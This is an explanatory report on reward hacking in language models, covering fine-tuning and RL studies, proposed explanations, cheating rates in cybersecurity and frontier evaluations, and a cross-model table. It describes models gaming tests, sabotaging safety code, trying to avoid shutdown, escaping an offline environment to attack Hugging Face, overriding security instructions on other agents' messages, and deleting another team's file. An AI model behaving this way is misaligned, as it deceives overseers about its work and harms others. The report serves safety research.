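*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, examines a case closer to tasks with a checker. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Taylor and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of it in small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and fine-tuned four models on them. The models then exploited scoring in new settings. When they could choose their grader, they tended to pick one that knew less. The largest model, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to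 avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues regard this evidence as preliminary because they trained the models on written examples rather than rewarding them for successful cheating.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did use rewards, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, whose automatic tests it could fool. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on other tasks, and when it worked on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that further Anthropic research published in August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

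One explanation for why such narrow training spreads is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and examples of deceit strengthen the bad ones. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern inside GPT-4o that is most active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model behave badly, and weakening it reversed much of the damage. Training on a few hundred good examples was also enough to restore normal behaviour. Another explanation, from Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, is that behaving badly everywhere is easier to learn than behaving badly in one subject. In their experiments, learning the general behaviour fitted the training data with a smaller change to the model, and they had to add a penalty to get the narrow behaviour. Both explanations could be true, because adopting a different character may be what makes the general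 behaviour easier to learn.

Another finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports the idea that the meaning of the behaviour matters. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still learned to exploit them. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, though, apparently because exploiting the tests with permission didn't teach the model that it was a cheat.

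This makes mistakes in the checker more serious for anyone who trains models on exact rule tasks. A script that accepts wrong answers can reward a model for cheating as well as fail to teach it the rule, and the model may then cheat on tasks that have no checker. Guo and colleagues had good reason to make their tasks simple enough for a short script to check and to review the scripts by hand.

Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see one another's work. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no work by others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

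### How often current models break the rules

Cheating is common even in models from the leading companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters. Cheating included looking up the answer online and attacking systems outside the task. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the institute's figures for five models. Each model made 475 attempts, and the share in which it tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

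Missing instructions can't fully explain why models cheat. Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the instructions sometimes made cheating more common. Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation either, since MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes refer to such an instruction in their reasoning and then ignore it.

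These failures have already caused harm outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. According to Chen and colleagues, some agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override their security instructions, which is a failure to follow the instruction hierarchy.

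The newest models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of reward hacking that covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Agents can cheat by tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task or doing things they aren't allowed to do. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows how often some of the models cheated.

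| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Large differences show that developers can make cheating much rarer, but not which training methods are responsible, because developers use many at once. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of its models' low rates comes from training on tasks like those in IH-Challenge.

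The ranking changes in Gray Swan's test of whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% over 15 attacks. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs in the other test. Resisting malicious instructions and not cheating therefore seem to be partly separate behaviours, and a model that has learned one may still need training in the other.
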